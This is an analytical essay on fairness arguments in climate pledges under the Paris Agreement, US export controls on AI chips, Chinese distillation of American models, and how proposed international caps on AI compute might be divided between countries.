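In Paris, governments replaced negotiated shares with national pledges, which they renew every five years. They also dropped the 1992 list of developed countries, which Tørstad and Sælen had found closely tied to the principles governments voiced. This was a loss for developing countries, and it gave the United States much of what the Senate had demanded in 1997. Yet the United States soon announced that it would leave and called the agreement unfair, which Climate Strategies describes as paradoxical. A previous president had negotiated the agreement, so this was hardly one government contradicting itself. Still, a party may keep calling an agreement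 unfair after the feature it objected to is removed.

The experiment by Anderson and colleagues gives some support to keeping the division out of negotiations. They had 414 people play an online game in which one player offered to pay part of the cost of preventing a climate catastrophe and another accepted or refused. After a refusal, the catastrophe might happen. Players differed in their wealth and in how much they had contributed to the danger.

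Players making offers paid less when the other player was rich or more to blame. Their own wealth and blame mattered mainly if they were altruistic. Players answering offers were willing to pay more the richer or more to blame they were themselves, regardless of the other player's wealth or blame. The researchers conclude that the public would support coordinated national action more readily than a global bargain. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because nobody in the game made a voluntary pledge.

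### What countries wrote

The decision that invited countries to explain why their pledges were fair did not define "fair". India wrote in its first pledge that it was "not a part of the problem", and Canada wrote that a fair agreement needed commitments from "all major emitters".

Winkler, Höhne and colleagues (2017), in *Countries start to explain how their climate contributions are fair*, read all 163 pledges that governments had submitted by October 2016, counting the European Union as one, and recorded the arguments in each. Most pledges contained more than one argument.

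| Argument for fairness | Pledges using it |
|---|---|
| The country is vulnerable to climate change | 108 |
| It emits a small share of the world total | 101 |
| Its emissions per head are low or falling | 60 |
| It belongs to the small island or least developed countries | 55 |
| Historical responsibility | 21 |

Vulnerability mostly matters for help with adapting to climate change, so the main argument countries made about cutting emissions was that their share of the world total is small. Of the 101 countries that used this argument, 86 each emit less than 0.3% of the total. But together the 101 emit 23.5% when the same dataset is used for all of them, or 18.2% by their own figures. The argument also favors countries with small populations. If the world consisted of 200 equal countries, each would emit 0.5% and could claim to be too small to matter.

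Countries' use of emissions per head to argue that their pledges are fair looks more clearly self-serving. Of the countries below the world average, 54% used this argument, and most of them cited their low level. Only 16% of those above the average used it, and two-thirds of these cited the trend in their emissions per head. China mentioned only its emissions relative to the size of its economy, a measure on which it ranks better than on emissions per head.

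But some countries missed their best argument. Mali had the lowest income and emissions per head of the twelve countries that Winkler and colleagues compared in detail, but it gave figures only for its small share of global emissions. Trinidad and Tobago left out the small-share argument, although that was the measure on which it did best of the four compared. These choices don't look like careful tactics. Officials may have copied the arguments of similar countries or written the passage in a hurry.

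Most countries gave little support for their fairness claims. In 75 pledges the country called its contribution fair without a detailed explanation, and in 86 it relied on its own experts. Only Nigeria and South Africa cited outside analysis. Only nine countries converted an argument into an amount of emissions, and none worked out what would happen if every country used the same rule. That test would have been the most useful, because it requires a government to apply its rule to others and consider the total emissions that would result.

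### Scores from outside

Outside researchers also assess whether countries' pledges are fair. Climate Action Tracker, a project that rates governments' climate targets, collects studies of what each country's fair emissions would be under many rules. It uses them to build a range of estimates for each country, as Climate Action Tracker's *Fair share* explains.

Suppose the studies would allow Ardia to emit between 100 and 300 million tonnes a year and Belmar between 200 and 800 million. A target a quarter of the way up the range is 150 million tonnes for Ardia and 350 million for Belmar. The project rates both targets by estimating how much the planet would warm if every country set its target a quarter of the way up its own range. Targets rated "insufficient" would lead to warming of up to about 3°C if every country chose the same point in its range. A country's target can therefore be fair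 by at least one study's definition and still get a bad rating.

Dooley, Holz and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement*, object that scorers bring in their own values. They reviewed sixteen studies that calculate countries' fair shares and found that ten presented themselves as neutral. Many of the ten relied on the existing-share rule, often indirectly, by starting every country at its present emissions and moving only gradually to a different rule. In some studies, existing shares determined how nearly half of the remaining carbon budget (the total the world can still emit within a temperature limit) was divided, which favours rich countries with high emissions. The reviewers call it "morally perverse" to treat existing shares as a principle of equity.

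The review also criticised Climate Action Tracker for discarding many studies as statistical outliers, which removed whole ethical positions. A poor country's case often rests on results that look extreme beside the rest, so discarding extremes isn't neutral. The project revised its method in September 2021, a few months after the review, and now gives equal weight to seven categories of rule and cuts 5% from each end of the combined results.

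Weighting the seven categories equally is also a choice. Three of them include past emissions in some form, so a view that favours late industrialisers counts three times. Merging these three into one would help Europe and the United States, even if the studies stayed the same.

A country's fair share also depends on when the count of past emissions begins. Britain owes far more if the count begins in 1850 than if it begins in 1990, by which time governments could no longer plead ignorance. Counting only from today favours high emitters most. Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of emissions allocations and ambition assessments immediately based on equity*, point out that starting from today rewards past inaction, and increasingly so over time.

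Those who score climate pledges can have interests too. CVF-V20, a group of climate-vulnerable countries, published *Fair Share Pathways to Combat Global Climate Breakdown*, which finds that virtually all of the poorest and most vulnerable countries are doing their fair share. The finding is probably right, since these countries have emitted little in any period and have little money, but the group had a stake in publishing it. The critics have a stake as well, because the first example their review gives of an openly ethical study is by three of the review's authors.

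The scores are still useful. Ritz (2022), in *Towards a Methodology for Specifying States' Mitigation Obligations*, argues that a tool used by Climate Action Tracker is the best available basis for working out what states legally owe. When a scorer publishes the rule, the start date and the results for every country, critics can challenge each of them, and few governments published as much in their pledges.

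Climate Action Tracker rated targets only against fair shares when it began in 2009, but it has since moved away from relying on fairness. Its *Redefining climate action* says it did so because the carbon budget has shrunk so much that every country must now start to decarbonise fully, while many fair-share studies would let some countries keep emitting at high levels.

### The pledges for 2035

Governments were due to submit new pledges in 2025, and many were late. By 27 March 2026, more than 130 of the 194 parties with earlier pledges had submitted new ones, according to the IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*. The United States left the Paris Agreement again in January 2026.

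Hooijschuur, den Elzen and colleagues (2026), in *The new NDCs for 2035*, calculate that countries' unconditional pledges would leave world emissions 8–9% below their 2019 level in 2035. Keeping warming likely below 2°C would take a cut of about 33%, and keeping it to 1.5°C about 59%. They then compared the pledges of fourteen members of the G20, the group of large economies, with three fairness rules:

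| Rule | Pledges that fit 1.5°C | Pledges that fit 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Start from present emissions and move to equal emissions per head | 2 (European Union, United Kingdom) | 9 |
| Equal emissions per head, counting past emissions | 3 (China, India, Türkiye) | 8 |
| Ability to pay | 0 | 5 |

At the stricter limit, the pledges of the two early industrialisers fit only the rule that leaves out past emissions, and those of the three later ones fit only the rule that counts them. At the looser limit, every pledge except Russia's fits at least one rule. Hooijschuur and colleagues warn that the pledges may still not be enough together, because a rule that is lenient to one country is usually strict to another. If each country picks the rule that suits it, every pledge can count as fair while the total still misses the limit by a wide margin.

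The table does not show that governments set their targets with these rules in mind. A country that has cut its emissions quickly from a high level tends to fit the first rule whatever its motives. The pledges of China, India and Russia also require very little, since they would allow higher emissions than current policies are likely to produce.

### Money and law

Poor countries' pledges often depend on help from rich ones, so the climate talks also involve disputes over who should pay and how much. In Baku in November 2024, governments set a goal of at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion a year, which the decision includes only as an aim for all public and private sources together. India's delegate called the document an "optical illusion". The decision does not say how much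 each donor owes, so each can again judge its own share.

Climate finance can be counted in money, but that has not ended the disagreement. Civil Society Equity Review's *Inequity, Inequality, Inaction* (2025), backed by a long list of campaign groups, objects that much of the finance arrives as loans, which add to poor countries' debts. Donors and their critics can both count in dollars yet measure different things, as when a donor counts a $100 million loan as $100 million of help.

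Countries still disagreed about finance at the talks in Antalya in November 2026, which ended without an overall political agreement. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected the final text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the European Union in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, and say many developing countries would have accepted the text. They wrote for the Third World Network, a campaign group that generally sides with developing countries.

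The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, found in July 2025 that countries have limited discretion in setting their pledges. Each pledge must reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and all the pledges together must be capable of holding warming to 1.5°C. The standard for each country varies with its past emissions, level of development and circumstances. The opinion isn't binding, though national courts can draw on it.

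This rules out the claim that a pledge is fair just because the country making it says so. But the Court gave no formula for combining past emissions with development. The pledges for 2035 plainly fail the collective test. To decide which country fell short, however, a judge still has to choose a rule and a start date for counting past emissions.

### What the explanations changed

Kyoto set targets for 37 countries, while the first round under Paris produced 163 pledges. Participation probably grew mostly because countries could choose their own targets, and a country that can simply call its target fair has little reason to stay away. The duty to justify the targets probably explains very little of the growth.

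Countries' fairness statements have become somewhat easier to compare. Governments have since required pledges to include fairness considerations, as Pelz (2025) notes in a guide to writing them. Winkler and colleagues had proposed going further, with a fixed menu of indicators and a top tier in which a country would show what its principle implies for all other countries. Progress on such guidance is slow. In Antalya, governments could not agree on guidance about the features of pledges and postponed the item to the next session.

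There is little sign that explaining why their pledges were fair led countries to make more ambitious ones. *Fairness conceptions and self-determined mitigation ambition under the Paris Agreement* compares how much countries talked about fairness with how ambitious their first pledges were, and reports no clear relationship, whether responsibility, capability and need are considered separately or together. The result is not conclusive because any rating of ambition depends on the rater's values, but a strong effect should have shown up. The IEA also finds that the new round of pledges implies no faster yearly emissions cuts than the old one.

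The Paris Agreement as a whole may have done more. *Countries' Climate Pledges Put World on Track for 12% Reduction in Emissions* (Igini, 2025) reports a United Nations estimate that, without the agreement, emissions would have risen by 20–48% between 2019 and 2035 instead of falling by about 12%. The estimate relies on a hypothetical world without the agreement and assumes that governments keep their promises. It also cannot separate the effect of the written explanations from the effects of other parts of the agreement, such as the five-year cycle, or of cheaper solar power.

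### Carbon and AI

Negotiators over AI face much the same argument, since some countries have a long head start and others want room to develop. Calls for different duties on AI are already modeled on the 1992 climate convention's phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities". The argument that a country's share is too small to matter would do less damage in AI than in climate, because most countries have very little advanced compute. If every country without a frontier developer excused itself from a compute limit, the limit would still cover most advanced compute.

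A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, and governments have agreed on a way to express amounts of other greenhouse gases in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Compute has units too, such as the number of calculations a chip can perform. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same number of calculations, so a limit that is fair and safe one year may be unfair and unsafe a few years later. Safety burdens have no common unit. If one company delays a model and another turns away a risky customer, each could claim to have sacrificed more, and an outsider would have no way to compare the two.

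Climate negotiators have also agreed on temperature limits, from which scientists can estimate how much the world may still emit, so anyone can check whether the pledges are enough to stay within those limits. Governments have not agreed on a comparable total for AI compute or AI risk. Without one, a scorer cannot work out what would happen if every country behaved like the one being scored, which is the most useful thing Climate Action Tracker does. Facts about AI are also harder to get. Analysts can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, but companies keep much of what they know about their models and data centres private.

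If China cuts its emissions, the United States benefits, and neither loses much by letting the other define its own fair effort. If both set their own compute limits, each will worry that the other's definition of fair gives the other a military advantage. Self-judged pledges therefore suit the sharing of AI's benefits better than limits on compute, because a country that gives too little doesn't threaten the others. But the dispute over climate finance suggests that donors and recipients will soon disagree about what counts as a gift.

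Burdens are easier to assign for AI than for climate change in one respect. Rich countries object to paying for emissions from before about 1990, arguing that they did not then know the harm they were doing. Today's frontier AI developers have published warnings about the risks of their own products, so they would find it hard to use the same excuse.

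## Export controls on AI chips and the copying of leading models

Countries have no agreement on sharing AI compute, so the United States decides much of the division by itself. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the factories that make them depend on American technology. The US government can therefore require a licence even for a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia. Since October 2022 it has used this power to keep the best chips from China, and it has changed its rules for other countries several times.

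### Who may buy the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the *AI Diffusion Rule* in January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier could import chips almost freely. Its 18 countries included Britain, Japan and Taiwan (TweakTown, *NVIDIA blasts Biden Administration for being misguided when it comes to AI*). China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could import almost none. The middle tier included everyone else, such as India, the Gulf states and, as Fortune (2025) reported, close partners like Switzerland, Poland and Israel.

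Until the end of 2027, each middle-tier country could import chips with the combined power of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip at the time, or twice that if its government signed a security agreement with Washington. India, with over 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as the United Arab Emirates, with about 11 million. This allowed the equivalent of one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 220 in the Emirates. Large American cloud companies could get permission to exceed the caps but had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

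In May 2025, days before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Industry and American allies had protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration promised a new system and meanwhile made separate deals. That week it agreed to a vast data centre campus in the Emirates, which promised in return to finance American data centres at least as large.

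In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms. Officials would review each application, and the rule limits shipments of a chip to China to half the number that American customers receive.

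Until November 2026, however, Chinese companies could legally use Nvidia's best chips without importing them, by renting them by the hour in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. Since 19 November, anyone supplying advanced chips has needed a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of compute to Chinese companies. American officials calculate a chip's units by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

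The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US government fears that buyers there pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule also formally repeals most of the 2025 tier system. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

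Congress may soon go further. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed three chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the bills needed Scott's approval to join the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Congress had not voted on the package as of 4 December.

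- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sold abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. It would give allies 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

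### What each party calls fair

The parties rarely name an allocation rule, but each of their arguments implies one.

| Party | Argument | Rule it implies | What the rule gives that party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Security, and a lead it earned | Existing share, with rivals excluded | Most of the world's compute and a say over the rest |
| Beijing | Every country's equal right to develop AI | Any country may buy what it can afford | The best chips, which it can afford |
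| India | Access for countries that lack compute | Need, or equal per head | A large claim for a sixth of the world's people |
| Gulf states | Trusted partners deserve access | Shares according to trust | Far more chips than population would justify |
| Nvidia | Open markets | Chips go to whoever pays | A sale in every case |

US politicians make two arguments for chip export controls that are easy to confuse. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren made the security argument, saying no American wants to "let the Chinese military use America's own AI technology against us". At the same hearing, Scott spoke of "preserving our sovereignty and dominance for generations to come" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren's argument would justify keeping chips from a hostile army even if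 the United States had no special claim to them. Scott's is a patriotic version of the existing-share rule, and it would also justify withholding chips from friendly countries.

The security argument for export controls is serious, but American policy has not followed it consistently. The 25% that buyers pay the United States on H200 sales does not make the chips any less dangerous. Defenders of the sales can reply that the H200 is a generation old and that selling it keeps Chinese buyers dependent on American suppliers. The exemption for American companies is harder to judge. An American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips without the licence that a Malaysian company needs. Washington can supervise the American company more easily, which is a good reason for the exemption, but the exemption also gives American companies more business.

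Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 holds that all countries "have equal rights to develop and use AI". This could mean equal compute per person, which would give China about 17% of the world's total and India slightly more. But Beijing's complaints are mostly about trade, so the equality it wants is an equal right to buy. After the November rule, its commerce ministry accused Washington of having "generalized the concept of national security" and undermined market rules, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. In July Beijing had denounced the chip bills as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). An equal right to buy helps a country with China's money a lot but does very little for Chad.

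Countries in the middle make whichever argument fits their circumstances. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said governance meant "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South". The United Arab Emirates is rich and has few people, so arguments from need or population would not help it much, and it offers loyalty and investment instead. In 2023 the head of G42, the main Emirati AI company, announced that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because "we cannot work with both sides". The European Union, some of whose members were in the middle tier, told Washington in January 2025 that it was an economic opportunity and not a security risk. All these claims serve the countries making them, and several are reasonable. If Washington's main worry is that chips end up in China, a country that can show its chips don't go there has a good case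 for being allowed to buy them.

Allies had some influence on the first version. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said it took account of "the desire of our allies to share in the benefits of this technology", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. Allies had more influence once they protested, but nothing suggests that anyone in Washington came to share their view of fairness. The Emirates got their chips after promising to invest. India also did well, since the November rule puts no general licence requirement on it.

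### Nvidia and the open market

Nvidia attacked the tier rule in January 2025 as an attempt to "rig market outcomes and stifle competition". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, still defends licensed sales to China, arguing that restrictions could give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Huang may be right about Huawei, but Nvidia also stands to gain from these sales. By Faisal's account, it earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips alone.

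Nvidia is less supportive of open markets for its own software. Most AI developers write programs for its CUDA system, whose licence forbids translating the output of CUDA's tools to run on other companies' chips.

Nvidia's view of the facts has also tended to suit its interests. In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At the December hearing, he accepted that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His opening statement, however, denied that the company had knowingly sold to anyone who diverted them, as CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) reports. Huang's earlier statement could have been sincere, since an executive who earns money from sales abroad has a strong incentive not to look hard for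 smugglers.

In a dispute over tracking chips, the industry's objection looks more like a tactic than a sincere belief. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking that the Chip Security Act would require "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's claim that Nvidia's staff privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a sponsor of the bill, nobody put the remark in writing, and the association also speaks for other companies. If Foster's account is accurate, though, it is rare evidence of what a party believed while its representatives argued something else.

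Those who want tighter controls have interests too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says the United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic would gain from this because it competes with Chinese developers and needs scarce chips itself. That doesn't refute Amodei's security argument, just as Nvidia's sales don't refute Huang's point about Huawei.

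### When China controls the supply

No experimenter can make governments swap roles, but on export controls the United States and China have at least changed places.

In 2012 China mined nearly all of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and it limited exports. President Obama complained to the World Trade Organization and said the United States would have no objection if China would "simply let the market work on its own". China replied that it was conserving a natural resource and had a right to control it. China lost the case in 2014.

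In October 2025 Beijing announced that even foreign goods with as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value would need a Chinese licence, with case-by-case review for makers of advanced chips. Beijing cited national security, while American officials called the plan a power grab. Beijing suspended it after the Chinese and American presidents met that month. The plan resembled the American chip rules, which also cover goods made abroad.

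Both governments seem to favour open trade in whatever the other one controls. Beijing can say that its 2025 controls were retaliation, and a government can consistently use export controls while wanting everyone to give them up. But retaliation doesn't explain China's 2012 limits, which came a decade before the chip controls. Washington can say that those limits had nothing to do with security, whereas its own chip rules do. But when Beijing did cite security in 2025, American officials were about as sceptical as Beijing is of Washington's security argument.

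### What American agencies mean by copying

A Chinese developer short of chips can save a lot of computing through *distillation*, in which it sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer never sees the stronger model's parameters, but its own model acquires some of the skill at a small part of the cost. Developers everywhere also distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions.

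On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is standard, but the Americans were objecting to its use without permission. The talks apparently changed neither side's position.

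In October Washington imposed sanctions over what it called theft of trade secrets and told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry said that this undermined "a fair competitive market environment" and that Chinese progress came from long-term research and investment, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side's estimate gives its own researchers more credit than the other side's does, much like the married couples whose claimed shares of the housework added up to more than 100%. The true contribution of distillation is probably between the two estimates, but nobody outside the companies has the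 data to measure it.

### The comparison with copyrighted books

American developers trained their models on books, news articles and images, mostly without asking the people who made them. They say this is *fair use*, the part of American copyright law that permits some copying without permission. OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that if Chinese developers could use all data and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Many Chinese commentators and American authors see a double standard when these developers object to others copying their models. The two kinds of copying differ in four main ways.

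**Contracts.** OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, whereas most authors have no contract with an AI company. But some of the material American developers used did come with terms. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos, and YouTube's chief executive said training on its videos would be a clear violation of its terms. Breach of contract is also normally a civil matter, so "theft" is a strong word for it.

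**False accounts.** Neither company sells its models in China. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Lying to get access is wrong whatever one thinks of distillation, and this is the strongest part of the American case. Yet Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

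A distilled model competes directly with the original, while a chatbot seldom replaces a novel it was trained on. American judges consider this kind of competition in fair-use cases. In February 2025 one rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's summaries of court cases in order to compete with it. That reasoning counts against distillers, although developers cannot easily claim copyright in their models' answers. It also counts against developers whose products summarise the news or generate stock photographs, because those products compete with the people whose work they were trained on.

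Copying an AI model can create a security risk that copying a novel does not. The copy may keep the model's hacking ability but lose its safeguards against helping hackers, and the Chinese military may use it. However, this risk would be just as worrying if the Chinese company had paid for every answer with the developer's permission. It is a reason to keep the capability from China, but it doesn't show that copying is theft.

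The similarities between the two cases are just as real. In both, a company learns without consent from work that took others a great deal of money or effort, and says that what it produces is new. The distillers behaved better in one respect, because those who used paid accounts paid the list price for the answers, while most authors got nothing. The answers also draw on what the authors wrote. The charge of double standards is therefore fair against anyone who calls distillation theft and unlicensed training on books progress, but not against an American developer whose only objection to distillation is the use of false accounts, provided it also objects to the use of pirated books.

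### If the positions were reversed

In the late eighteenth century, when the United States was behind Britain in industry, Britain banned the export of textile machinery. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury Secretary, proposed in 1791 that the government reward people who brought in foreign inventions. He complained of a "selfish and exclusive policy" abroad and, in the same passage, suggested that the United States might ban exports of some American machines. American law also gave foreign authors no copyright until 1891, which Charles Dickens objected to. This history doesn't bind American officials today, but it suggests that American views of copying depended partly on whether the country had more to copy than to protect.

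China has behaved similarly where it leads. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, Beijing put export controls on the kind of recommendation technology that TikTok uses. In 2025 a Beijing court ruled for the company behind Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, against a rival that had copied the structure and parameters of one of its AI models for a cartoon filter. The case shows that Chinese developers want protection for their models too, but it doesn't show how the court would rule on the six companies, because copying parameters is cruder than distillation.

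DeepSeek is more consistent than most. It released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone distil it, so it allows others to do what it is accused of doing. But giving a model away also helps a company that is behind win users, so a better test of its consistency would be whether it still allows distillation if it takes the lead.

The ruling on Anthropic's books suggests a rule that each side could apply to itself, which is to judge how a company got its material separately from what it did with it. American developers would have to stop calling it theft when a customer openly buys a model's answers and trains on them, though they could still sue for breach of contract. Chinese companies would have to stop using false accounts. The rule would restrict the Chinese side more, because OpenAI and Anthropic won't sell to Chinese companies, which leaves a developer in Beijing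 no honest way to buy the answers. The Chinese government would call this refusal unfair, for the same reasons it objects to the chip controls.

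## Dividing a limit on AI compute between countries

American export controls restrict only the compute that other countries can buy. Several groups of researchers have proposed treaties that would restrict the United States as well. These treaties would bind governments, unlike the limits that AI companies propose for themselves.

Proposals to limit AI focus on compute because it is the easiest part of AI to control. Only a few companies make advanced chips, and inspectors can find and count the chips. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate any training run above a set number of calculations. The proposals differ widely on the number. *An international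 treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, suggests 10²¹, while the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher.

A cap on the world's total compute raises the question of shares, because if the total has to fall from 100 units to 80, somebody has to give up 20. A ceiling on each training run also implies a division, though less obviously. The ceiling is the same for every country, but each country keeps the chips it already has.

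### What three proposals imply

In their review, Scholefield and colleagues recommend a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would set one training threshold for all countries. Government AI safety institutes would audit each model above the threshold during its development, and governments would have to pause the work if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. The treaty would set no national shares, so a country with 70% of the world's chips would keep 70%. It would also give more influence to countries with a safety institute. When the review appeared, Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had one or something similar. A country without one would have to rely on foreigners to judge its models, though Scholefield and colleagues mention regional institutes as a possible remedy.

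The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people, has published a much stricter draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) has the same limits.

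Under this draft, chips in large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. A council could limit yearly chip production to roughly what countries need to replace old chips and expand modestly. Compute would therefore stay close to existing shares, but control would shift to the United States and China, which would start as the council's only members, each with a veto. Any training run above 10²² calculations would need written approval from both countries' inspectors, so an Indian company would need permission from Washington and Beijing to train a mid-sized model. The two countries would pay the regular budget. Scher and colleagues say the arrangement reflects geopolitical reality and expect that the council may grow.

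Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a system modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five countries kept their nuclear weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any. An international agency would check whether countries regulate frontier AI properly, and only those that passed could import large quantities of the best chips. The proposal sets no limit on the world's total compute. Members could buy as many of these chips as they could afford, and other countries would get none.

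Belfield concedes that critics may call this an unfair divide between haves and have-nots, and that rich importers such as Saudi Arabia may resent it. Belfield replies that export controls already shut China out, whereas this agreement would let excluded countries in once they complied. That reply is weak in China's case, because Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies and not to include China.

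### A cut from 100 units to 80

Suppose the world agrees to cut its compute from 100 units to 80. The figures are invented, but the population and income shares are close to those of the United States, China and the rest of the world.

| | Leader | Challenger | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute today | 70 units | 15 units | 15 units |
| Share of population | 4% | 17% | 79% |
| Share of income | 26% | 17% | 57% |

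Here is what each party would have left under five rules:

| Rule | Leader | Challenger | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing shares | 56 | 12 | 12 |
| Leader bears 85% of the cut, challenger 15% | 53 | 12 | 15 |
| Parity between leader and challenger | 34 | 34 | 12 |
| Shares by income | 20.8 | 13.6 | 45.6 |
| Equal per head | 3.2 | 13.6 | 63.2 |

Under parity, everyone else gets the same 12 units as under existing shares, and the leader and the challenger split the remaining 68 equally. Under the 85/15 rule, the leader gives up 17 units and the challenger gives up 3.

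The leader does best under existing shares, the challenger under parity, and everyone else under equal shares per head. The leader can argue that if every country gives up a fifth, all make the same sacrifice. The challenger can reply that two rivals will only trust a treaty that leaves neither stronger. Everyone else can point out that most people live in neither country. The challenger might also argue for equal shares per head, which would give it only slightly more than existing shares but would hurt its main rival far more, as in the climate talks.

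A majority vote would not settle the matter, because whichever rule the three parties chose from the table, two of them would prefer another. The challenger and everyone else would prefer equal shares per head to the 85/15 rule, because both would get more. The leader and everyone else would prefer the 85/15 rule to parity, and the leader and the challenger would prefer parity to equal shares per head.

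The parties could also apply a rule to the cut instead of the cap. Dividing the remaining 80 units by income leaves the leader with 20.8. If they instead divide the cut of 20 units by income, the leader gives up 5.2 and keeps 64.8, while everyone else drops from 15 units to 3.6. The leader's negotiators could accurately say that their citizens were giving up the most per person, even though the leader would keep more compute than if the cap were divided by existing shares.

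Equal shares per head would also require about 48 units to move to countries that now have 15 between them, which would make inspection harder. The MIRI draft forbids countries from spreading chips over more sites than inspectors can watch. This is a real safety reason to leave chips in large data centres, though it also favours the leader, which has most of them. If countries could rent out their shares, the chips could stay where they are, and the rule for dividing compute would mainly determine which countries the leader pays to use their shares.

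### Why no rule stands out

The parties have so much to argue about because they are unequal, like the users in the fishery experiments. Parson and Zeckhauser (1995), in *Cooperation in the Unbalanced Commons*, point out that every reasonable rule would give identical countries the same answer, while unequal countries have no such obvious answer. Parson and Zeckhauser expect negotiators to favour, often sincerely, whichever rule helps their own side. Each side also has a reason to commit publicly to its own rule, hoping the others will give way to avoid a breakdown.

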